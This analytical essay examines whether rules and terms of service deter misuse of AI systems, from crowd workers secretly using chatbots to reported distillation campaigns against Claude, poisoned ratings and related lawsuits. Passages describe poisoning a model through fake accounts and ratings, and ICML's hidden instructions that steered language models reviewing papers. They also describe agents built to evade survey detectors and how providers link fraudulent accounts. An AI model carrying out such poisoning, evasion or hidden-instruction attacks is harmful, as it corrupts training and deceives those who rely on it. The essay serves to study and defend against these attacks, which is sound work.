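| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On its own, the direct request reduced use from 27.6% to 24.0%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The evidence is stronger across all three columns, where use averaged 24.4% with no request and 18.6% with the direct one, a statistically significant difference in the researchers' model. If that average is right, the direct request prevented about a quarter of the cheating. The indirect request made almost no difference.

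Each obstacle reduced use slightly more than the direct request did, from about 27% to between 19% and 20%, averaged over the three rows. Combining the direct request with either obstacle lowered use to about 16%, so more than half of the original cheating remained even under the strictest treatment.

The direct request included a warning about monitoring, so it didn't test the effect of a rule alone. Some workers may have complied because they respected the researchers' wishes, and others because they expected to be caught. A rule without the warning might have had less effect.

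### How the researchers detected cheating

The percentages in the table are estimates from a classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on human summaries written before ChatGPT and summaries by OpenAI's models. They had tried it on an earlier batch of 168 workers whose keystrokes they recorded. It classified 55% of the summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when the worker hadn't.

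The researchers also looked for near-certain signs of cheating. ChatGPT's website sometimes added four blank lines to text that people copied from it, and some workers finished faster than anyone could have read the abstract and typed a summary. Finally, the researchers asked the workers whether they had cheated, after promising that they would not be penalized for an honest answer.

Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed a near-certain sign of using AI admitted it. When there was no obstacle to cheating, the direct request cut the share who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell by less than four percentage points. The rule seems to have made people less willing to confess as well as somewhat less likely to cheat. A company that relied on users to report whether they had followed a rule could easily conclude that it worked far better than it did.

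The direct request may also have worsened the summaries that workers wrote themselves. Among summaries classified as human-written, those written under the direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's essential terms. Perhaps some workers who gave up the chatbot put little effort into writing their own summaries.

### Repeats in online surveys

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) came closest to repeating the experiment. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey on Prolific about drones and privacy. They asked 50 participants to agree not to use AI and gave another 50 the same survey without that request. They suspected AI use mainly when a participant had copied the questions and pasted in long answers from elsewhere.

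Xu and Malkin flagged four people in the group without the request and none in the group with it. If the request had no effect, a split this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. After correcting for the number of comparisons they had made, they called the result inconclusive. Another 50 people took a longer survey without any request, and only one of them was flagged.

The choice of platform affected suspected AI use far more than the request did. When Xu and Malkin ran the survey without the request on Mechanical Turk, they suspected 83.7% of participants of using AI, compared with 8% on Prolific, although they required an approval rate above 98% on both. About two fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related IP addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person.

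Other surveys of AI use also found large differences between suppliers of participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found failure rates of 6% to 41% on its AI tests across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people who took the tests in person. The studies used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable with each other. A chatbot company that takes ratings from anybody with an email address has little control over where its raters come from.

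Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. In addition, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. People who would otherwise have pasted in AI text may have typed nonsense instead, since preventing one kind of bad contribution doesn't make uninterested participants give good ones.

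Researchers commonly use warnings anyway. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI answers in their own crowdsourced data. Of those 44, 31 had expected the problem and taken precautions, and about two thirds of the 31 had included a warning. This doesn't show that warnings fail, because researchers whose warnings worked perfectly would have had no AI answers to notice. Velutharambath and colleagues also suggest that a warning might give people the idea of using AI. Neither experiment showed any sign of this, but everyone already knew about ChatGPT. Far fewer chatbot users have thought about manipulating the next model with their ratings, so a rule against poisoning may be more likely to give people the idea.

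### AI agents that read the rule

The request not to use AI had its clearest effect on AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser for a user. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in the survey, sometimes adding an instruction to avoid detection. Claude's agent completed the survey in 17 of 30 attempts without the request and refused all 30 times with it. Perplexity's agent completed 21 surveys without the request and 7 with it. Gemini's agent refused every time, with or without the request.

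So a visible rule might stop some automated ratings, if the person behind them uses an off-the-shelf agent whose training makes it respect such requests. A determined person could build an agent without that training. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) did roughly this for surveys, building a synthetic respondent that evaded standard quality checks. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily recognised simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several clues about the agents' behaviour worked better, though targeted instructions could remove individual clues.

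Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think Westwood exaggerates the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, they point out that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks participants over time. One of them works for Prolific, which sells that kind of tracking, but the distinction is sound. It also suggests that the difficulty of keeping up an identity is more likely to stop a determined person than any wording on the page is.

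### Posting the rules in a science forum

The best evidence in favour of rules comes from r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. Volunteer moderators there remove jokes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments. J. Nathan Matias worked with them for 29 days to test whether displaying the rules would change how people behaved. His software posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators adjusted their view of the site so they couldn't see which discussions had it.

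Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reproduces the notice, which named the kinds of comments moderators would remove and ended with "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules.

Matias (2016) summarised the results in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, and updated the summary when the final paper came out in 2019. Across 2,190 discussions, the notice raised newcomers' compliance by about 8 percentage points, to roughly 61%. The share of their comments that broke the rules fell by between a sixth and a fifth. The notice also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average.

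Because of that increase, the forum may have ended up with more bad comments. If both averages applied to the same discussion, 100 newcomer comments with about 48 violations would become 170 comments with about 66. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) found that removals of all comments rose by 36.1% in ordinary discussions. This was unwelcome for moderators, who have to deal with every violation. A company that trains on an average of many ratings would probably care more about the share of bad ratings, and in the forum the share of bad comments fell.

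Matias couldn't tell whether the notice persuaded individuals to behave better or attracted better-behaved people, because his software recorded only those who commented. A forum benefits either way, but a chatbot company probably can't rely on attracting better-behaved people, since hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of its rules on ratings.

The earlier analysis also estimated an effect of only 2.2 points across all commenters, including regulars, compared with 7.3 for newcomers. Regulars presumably knew the rules already. In 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, which used a longer notice full of other instructions, comments from newcomers fell by 65.5%. Matias suggested several possible reasons, including the length of the notice and the different audience, but 24 sessions are too few to decide between them.

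### Almost nobody reads the terms

Newcomers to r/science saw three short sentences in the discussion they were about to join, whereas terms of service are long and usually appear as a link on a sign-up page. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the terms and privacy policies of 70 digital services and found that 57 of them would take an hour or more to read.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested how people treat terms of service. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed. The terms allowed the company to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these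 clauses. In a later version of the study, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) found that 83.4% of older adults accepted terms that included a request for a kidney.

People in a study may suspect that nothing real is at stake, so records of ordinary browsing are stronger evidence. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used such records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

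This figure may not apply exactly to chatbots. An earlier version of the study, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), used data from January 2007 and left out companies that made customers click "I agree" during checkout. Chatbot users who have to agree before signing up might open the terms a little more often. But the researchers used a generous definition of reading, which included keeping the licence open for just over a second. And in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

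If two people in a thousand read the terms, a clause that works only when read can influence at most 0.2% of the people it applies to. Using the NameDrop figure, the limit would be about 2%. The direct request to crowd workers prevented perhaps a quarter of the cheating. So moving a rule from the terms to the screen where people act could easily make it ten times as effective, and perhaps a hundred times.

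People can also guess what a document forbids. The sleep-remedy seller with sixty accounts surely suspects that the company wouldn't approve, even if he hasn't read its terms. An ordinary user is less likely to suspect that a thumbs-up could break a rule, so an honesty rule for ratings would need to be visible.

### The chance of being caught and the size of the penalty

Some people know a rule and would still like to break it. In the simplest model of deterrence, such a person breaks the rule if

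g > p × L

where g is what he gains by it, p is the chance he thinks he has of being caught, and L is what he would then lose. Raising either p or L should deter people. In practice a severe penalty that people don't expect to suffer may not deter them much.

The r/science notice threatened only a small penalty, the removal of a comment, but made it sound likely by mentioning 1,200 moderators. The threat was credible because moderators had removed roughly half of newcomers' comments in the month before the experiment. The direct request to crowd workers also mentioned monitoring, but didn't specify a penalty. Both messages had some effect. But Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers who knew of research into AI use on these platforms were no less likely to cheat. Knowing that somebody studies the problem apparently doesn't make workers expect to be caught.

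The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where professional researchers who submit papers also review other people's, had a much harsher penalty. Reviewers who broke its rules on AI use risked losing their own submissions. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers broke rules they had explicitly agreed to, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

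The conference caught them by hiding instructions in the papers it sent out for review, which caused a language model to put telltale signs in its review (Library Learning Space, 2026). Reviewers who didn't know about the hidden instructions had no reason to think they were likely to be caught, so the severe penalty may have done little to deter them. But the penalty may have deterred many others, and there was no comparison group to check this against. The ICML case doesn't show whether the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and neither do the experiments, because none of them varied the two separately.

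For false ratings on a chatbot, the chance of being caught (p) and the loss if caught (L) are both usually small. Suppose a user would pay $20 to avoid losing his account and thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will notice. The expected penalty is 20 cents, which is enough to discourage someone with nothing to gain but not someone with a product to sell. If he can replace the account for free, L is close to zero and even certain detection won't deter him.

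### From paid workers to chatbot users

Crowd workers have a reason to cheat, because they're paid by the task, and a reason to behave, because a bad record can lose them future work. An ordinary chatbot user neither gains nor loses anything by giving a false rating. A rule might therefore work better on chatbot users, if they notice it, than it did on crowd workers, who had to give up easy money to follow it.

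Many bad ratings probably come from inattention, which is harder to forbid than using ChatGPT. The crowd workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment knew whether they were using ChatGPT, so they knew what obeying would involve. In *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024) tested warnings against inattentive answers in a randomized experiment with 812 people on Mechanical Turk, and found that simply presenting a warning did not reduce carelessness. Careless answering resembles clicking thumbs-up without reading the whole answer more closely than using ChatGPT does.

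Unlike chatbot users, forum newcomers want other people to see what they write. They can also see comments disappear when moderators enforce the rules. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer never finds out whether the company kept the rating, so they get no evidence that it enforces its terms.

None of these experiments specifically recruited people who enjoy breaking the rule, as some of BlenderBot 3's visitors did. The nearest evidence is discouraging. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,081 people saw one of seven messages, or none, as they entered an imitation social media site. The messages included reminders of what others do, what others approve of and how a person's reputation might suffer. None of them significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. A notice may even make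 breaking the rule more appealing to someone who wants to see what he can get away with, although none of these studies measured that.

A chatbot company could cheaply test whether asking users to follow a rule improves their ratings. It could put a sentence beside the thumbs icons for a random half of its users, asking them to rate only answers they have read and to rate them honestly. Paid judges who don't know which users saw the sentence could check a sample of ratings from both halves. The company would also need to count how many people stopped rating, since a notice that drives away careful users could leave it with worse data. It should run the test for months, because users who see the same sentence every day will probably stop noticing it.

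## Fake accounts at Anthropic: enforcing terms by banning users

Chatbot users usually gain nothing by giving false ratings, but a rival AI company can gain a great deal by breaking Anthropic's terms, because answers from Anthropic's Claude models are excellent training data for the rival's own models. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic doesn't let competitors distil Claude.

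Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The laboratories wanted good answers from Claude to copy, and Anthropic doesn't report that they tried to poison the model by changing how it behaves. The case is still a test of whether terms bind a determined party. Terms often fail because the rule doesn't clearly cover the act or because users don't know about it. Here the rule clearly covers the copying, and companies that publish their own terms can hardly have been unaware of it.

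### Three laboratories, then seven

The three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model for training, having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers who ran the fake accounts. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

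In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own reseller through a shell company |
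| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

All three laboratories from the February statement appear again in September, so bans and a public accusation didn't stop the copying. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the February statement doesn't give the period it covers and Anthropic may have become better at finding this traffic.

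Alibaba's case suggests the same. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to the US Senate's banking committee on 10 June to report 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total includes at least 122 million exchanges that weren't counted in the letter, either because they came later or because Anthropic hadn't yet found them. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba continued after a White House memo about distillation.

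According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. If any of those customers rated an answer, they were rating Claude rather than the model they thought they were using.

### Replies from the companies and the two governments

None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February statement. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times in June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who regarded the allegations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

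A Moonshot employee did answer a related accusation in July. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios had claimed that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes the employee joking that Moonshot must have set a world record, since K3 came out only 15 days after Fable. But Anthropic had first launched Fable on 9 June, about five weeks before K3, and a company can add distilled data late in training. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim.

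China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as lacking evidence and legal backing, and argued that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

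That second statement responded to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a formal advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list, and described copying from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. Their chronology has at least one error. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September that year.

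Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in accusing them. The agencies' support strengthens the accusation, but they may have relied on records from the same American companies that outsiders can't check. A Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reproduced in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), provides more independent evidence. In one of the papers, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to generate training material. This evidence makes large-scale distillation believable, but it doesn't show who ran the fake accounts.

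The same article reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July. The regulators were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Both houses of Congress have considered blacklisting companies that distil American models. Fortune (2026) also described a bill, then in committee, to restrict foreign companies' use of American technology through cloud services.

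### How a provider connects the accounts

A single request is rarely enough to detect copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which many honest customers might send. The prompt became suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A provider therefore has to compare accounts for traits that unrelated customers seldom share. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. This suggests that one party controls the accounts, but identifying that party takes more work. Anthropic matched technical details in Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's published product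 plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

Accidental matches are a problem for a large provider. Suppose it has ten million accounts and checks three unrelated traits, and any two accounts have a one in a thousand chance of sharing each trait. The chance that two accounts share all three is one in a billion. But ten million accounts make about 50 trillion pairs, so around 50,000 pairs would match by chance. A group of 200 accounts that all match each other is much stronger evidence, though the group could still be a university department whose staff share a network, a purchasing card and working hours.

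A provider needs less evidence to exclude a customer's data from training than to ban the customer. A mistaken ban takes the service away from an honest customer, whereas a mistaken exclusion doesn't affect the customer and loses the company only a few records out of millions. So a company worried about poisoning could leave doubtful groups out of training well before it had enough evidence to ban anyone. It would still have to monitor what it excluded, because a model trained without data from any university departments might serve academics badly.

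Poisoning would probably be harder to spot than this copying was, because the laboratories needed millions of exchanges, while sixty accounts that each rate a few answers about insomnia would barely stand out. But the company would have more time to find them. A ban cannot recover Claude's answers once a rival has saved them. False ratings, however, stay in the company's own logs until the next training run, so it may still be able to discard them if it finds them several weeks late.

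### The price of a new account

After Anthropic bans an account, whoever was behind it can return by paying for another. Resellers replace banned accounts, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

That price matters less the more each account can do before the provider closes it. The accounts in the February statement averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. If a replacement cost $5, an invented figure, bans would have added less than a cent to the price of an exchange. At $50, they would have added about seven cents, which a company training a major AI model could easily afford. A $50 price would be much more discouraging to someone who could get only a few useful ratings from each account, which is one reason to limit each account's influence.

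Identity checks can make fake accounts harder to set up. Anthropic may ask users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. The check works best when each person can pass it only once, because each new account then requires a new person. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it means a fake account can operate until something about it looks wrong. Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

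Charging for access has a similar effect, and the provider can compare payment details across accounts. But resellers often used stolen cards, or access keys stolen from real customers. Someone else then pays the bill, and closing the account may hurt the victim more than the thief.

Regional limits also raise the price of access for everyone in China, including people who only want help with their homework, and these people can end up using the same resellers as the laboratories. At least one reseller mixed its other customers' requests with the copying, which made the copying harder to detect. Because ordinary users break the regional rule too, breaking it is weak evidence that someone is distilling Claude.

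### Making the copied answers less useful

The largest reported reduction came after Anthropic changed what the laboratories could extract. The laboratories particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model produces before its final answer. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data harvested by roughly 90–99%, according to early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that this figure refers to reasoning, so the copying of ordinary answers may have fallen by less.

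Some outside reporting supports this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. An unnamed source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, so bans may explain part of the drop in stolen data. But Anthropic had been banning accounts for months while the copying continued, which suggests that the new safeguards caused most of the drop. 杨 puts the safeguards' false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a provider with ten million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

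The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended going further, by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copies less useful. An American company that did this would be deliberately giving a rival spoiled training data, which is very close to poisoning. The agencies also found that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures. These companies are already filtering data from a source they have reason to distrust, much as a chatbot company must filter its users' ratings.

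### What the terms contributed

The terms gave customers notice that Anthropic forbids distillation. This didn't stop the seven laboratories, but it may have stopped others. We wouldn't hear about a company that considered copying Claude, read the terms and decided against it.

The terms also gave Anthropic simple grounds for closing accounts. In May 2026 it banned researchers who had been using Claude to redesign toxins, apparently for medical purposes. Anthropic considers intent in this kind of research too hard to judge reliably from the chats, but it didn't have to judge intent here because the researchers had broken its rule on supported regions.

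A limit on the number of accounts per person could also help against poisoning, because it is much easier to show that one person runs sixty accounts than that their ratings are dishonest. Anthropic's consumer terms don't contain such a limit, and adding one would probably help more than a general ban on manipulating the model.

Monitoring also depends partly on what the customer has agreed to. Every service in AIAL's comparison mentions automated detection or filtering in its terms, which makes it harder for users to object that they weren't warned. But a contract can restrict monitoring too. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' chats, and it lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways people evade its controls.

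The terms added very little to Anthropic's ability to discard data, since a company can leave a chat out of training whether or not the user broke the terms. Much of the laboratories' traffic came through the API, which Anthropic doesn't train on anyway.

Anthropic could probably have acted as quickly without any of these clauses. It controls the servers, so it can refuse a request or close an account in seconds whatever the contract allows. Stolen cards would be reason enough to close many of the accounts. The October safeguards restrict what anyone can extract, whether or not they have breached the terms. Noticing the accounts and working out who ran them took longer. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but attributed more than 13 million exchanges to the campaign.

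Banning users without terms of service would have been riskier, because paying customers who lost access could more easily have complained of unfair treatment, whether or not a court agreed. Anthropic would also have found it harder to persuade others to help. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as AsiaOne's article notes, and the three agencies based part of their case on breaches of the companies' terms of use. Anthropic's terms let it describe distillation, a common technique, as unauthorised when a rival uses it on Claude.

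However, terms apply only to people who accept them. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which it could do without opening an account. Anthropic can ban the reseller that recorded them, but not a buyer who was never its customer.

### Campaigns to corrupt training data

The same limitation affects rules against poisoning when the bad data comes from the web. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that hopes to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or deliberately corrupted material. TechRadar treats the movement as both a protest and a security concern, and warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

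It is unclear who runs this movement, or whether anyone does. There seems to be no published evidence that it has made ChatGPT, Gemini or any other released chatbot worse. That doesn't prove it has failed, because some of the material may not reach a model until long after its author posts it, and outsiders would struggle to tell a planted error from one the chatbot would have made anyway.

Terms of service offer almost no protection against people who plant false pages on the web. AI companies download web pages automatically, and someone who plants a false one may never have used a chatbot. Even someone with a ChatGPT account has accepted terms that mainly cover using ChatGPT, not publishing pages on their own website. OpenAI could close the account by stretching its interference clause to cover the page, but the page would stay online. The site's host may have rules against spam or deception,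 but it is unlikely to prioritize enforcing them for an AI company's benefit. AI companies therefore have to protect themselves when they choose which pages to train on.

In a campaign that uses a chatbot's own prompts and ratings, by contrast, everyone who takes part through an account has accepted the company's terms. The clauses on abuse and interference probably apply, and a public call to damage the model makes the purpose much clearer than a false thumbs-up alone. Open recruitment also shows the company what to look for. If organisers asked people to praise wrong answers about a particular subject, the company could examine ratings on that subject from the day the appeal appeared.

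But the methods that Anthropic used against resellers would be much less useful against a protest. They are designed to find one party pretending to be many, and a protest consists of many real people. A thousand volunteers with one account each could pass identity checks, pay with their own cards and live in supported countries. Some would stop if they feared losing a tool they need for work. Others would hardly mind a ban, since they want people to stop using these chatbots.

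## What a company could win in court, and what the law requires of it

Closing accounts won't deter everyone, but a judge can also order someone to pay for the damage they did, and can fine or jail them if they ignore an order to stay off the service. There seems to be no reported case of an AI company suing a user over false ratings, but a hypothetical case shows the difficulties such a suit would face.

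### Suing the sleep-remedy seller

Suppose the seller's sixty accounts give 6,000 thumbs-ups to answers that mention his brand. The company trains its next model on this feedback, the model recommends his remedy to other users, and the company sues him in an American court for breach of contract.

The company needs to show that he agreed to its terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, does not enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages with a notice that continuing means accepting the terms fall between the two. Henderson and Lemley found that Anthropic made people accept its terms to create an account. They put ChatGPT's sign-in page in the middle group in their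 text but in the unenforceable group in a caption, which suggests that lawyers could argue over how to classify such pages.

The seller registered sixty times, so he would struggle to deny having seen the terms. Someone who used a chatbot without logging in would have a better defence. When Meta sued Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, the court rejected Meta's contract claim because Bright Data could reach the posts without an account.

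The company must also identify a clause that the seller broke by using sixty fake accounts to upvote answers recommending his product. If it relies on a general ban on interfering with the service, he could reply that he used the thumbs icon as the company invited him to, and courts tend to read an unclear clause against whoever wrote it. He could even deny that the ratings were false, since he presumably does like those answers. A breach of a ban on fake accounts would be easier to prove, but the company could recover only the loss caused by that breach. It would have to argue that it limits accounts partly to stop one person's ratings from counting sixty times.

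Proving who ran the accounts may be easier in court than outside it. The company only has to show that the seller more likely than not ran them, and it can ask the judge to order payment firms and internet providers to hand over customer details. This works less well across borders. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that intermediaries and layered accounts make it hard to establish who is behind the conduct and whether that person ever became a party to the contract.

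Causation is probably harder. The company could train a second reward model without the 6,000 ratings and check whether the preference for the remedy disappears. Even if it does, the seller has a good reply, because a company usually can't recover a loss it could reasonably have avoided, and these ratings were in its logs for weeks or months before training. The reply would be weaker if the company had run sensible filters and the seller had evaded them.

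Losses from a poisoning attack may be easier to prove than losses in other disputes over AI terms. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to establish when someone misuses a model's answers, because the company usually doesn't claim to own them. A poisoning attack, however, creates repair costs. If the company spent $40,000 on the investigation and $160,000 on retraining and testing, timesheets and computing invoices would support both figures. Subscribers who left because they no longer trusted the model would be much harder to count.

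A company could avoid some of this by fixing the damages in advance. The social network X does this for scraping, with terms that set damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone views in breach of its limits. Courts will enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if its purpose is to punish. A fixed charge for each fake account might pass that test, but it would be risky to rely on against consumers, particularly in Europe, where the law on unfair terms is stricter.

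The seller also has to be able to pay. If he has $30,000 and the company has an even chance of winning, it can expect to recover $15,000, which would cover its legal fees for only a short time. The company would also have to disclose how it selects and filters ratings, which would help others who want to poison the model. Suing makes more sense against a large supplement company, or when the main aim is a court order barring the seller from the service. Such an order would cover any new accounts he opens, while a ban only closes the accounts the company has found.

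### Why the terms may be a mirage

Henderson and Lemley doubt that many AI terms would survive in court, partly because AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' answers or in the numerical settings of a trained model. The answers have no human author, and an automatic process chose the settings. A software owner can attach conditions to a licence because copyright bars anyone from copying the software without permission. Without copyright, an AI company has to rely on the user's promise to follow its terms.

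That promise may not be enough either, because US copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material, since otherwise a company could use a contract to regain control over something that Congress left free for everyone.

Courts disagree about how far copyright preemption reaches. In 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not preempted, and many courts have followed it. The Second Circuit took the opposite view in 2022, ruling against the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court refused to let it control copying through its terms of service. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, rejected X's claims against Bright Data on similar grounds,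 finding that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms that hundreds of millions of people had accepted.

This argument applies most strongly to clauses that forbid users to train rival models on a chatbot's answers, because those clauses restrict what people may do with uncopyrightable text. Henderson and Lemley also object on principle that the companies defend training on everybody else's writing as fair while forbidding others to train on their chatbots' answers.

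### Whether the argument reaches a poisoning clause

The seller put information into the service and copied nothing. The company would have the same complaint even if anyone were free to reuse its model's answers. A clause against poisoning restricts conduct that copyright law doesn't regulate.

Henderson and Lemley consider clauses on "responsible use", such as bans on fraud or malicious code, though they don't discuss poisoning. They imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign that used ChatGPT to write its posts. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the effect on the company, not to the copying. They think responsible-use clauses have a better chance in court than bans on competition, though Judge Alsup's reasoning could threaten some of them too. The case against the seller is stronger on this point because he didn't republish ChatGPT's text, as the campaign did.

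Judge Alsup included likes in the material that X couldn't stop others from collecting. A company suing over poisoning would be trying to stop people from faking likes, so preemption would probably not defeat a clause against poisoning, although no court has ruled on such a clause.

### Lawsuits since 2024

Henderson and Lemley reported in a December 2024 preprint that no model maker had tried to enforce its terms with monetary penalties or an injunction. Companies had only suspended accounts. They repeated the finding in the published 2025 version, but by then there was at least a partial exception.

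Microsoft filed a suit under seal in December 2024 against a group that altered its AI services and resold access to them. The group gave its customers instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) notes that the company's terms prohibited this, and that bypassing the safeguards took deliberate effort. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The amended complaint named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*. Collecting damages from all of them would be difficult. The case is also limited evidence about terms of service, because Microsoft could sue over the bypassed safeguards and resold access without relying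 on a contract.

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, relied on its terms more directly. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of breach of contract, computer misuse and other wrongs. The company filed similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health in June 2025.

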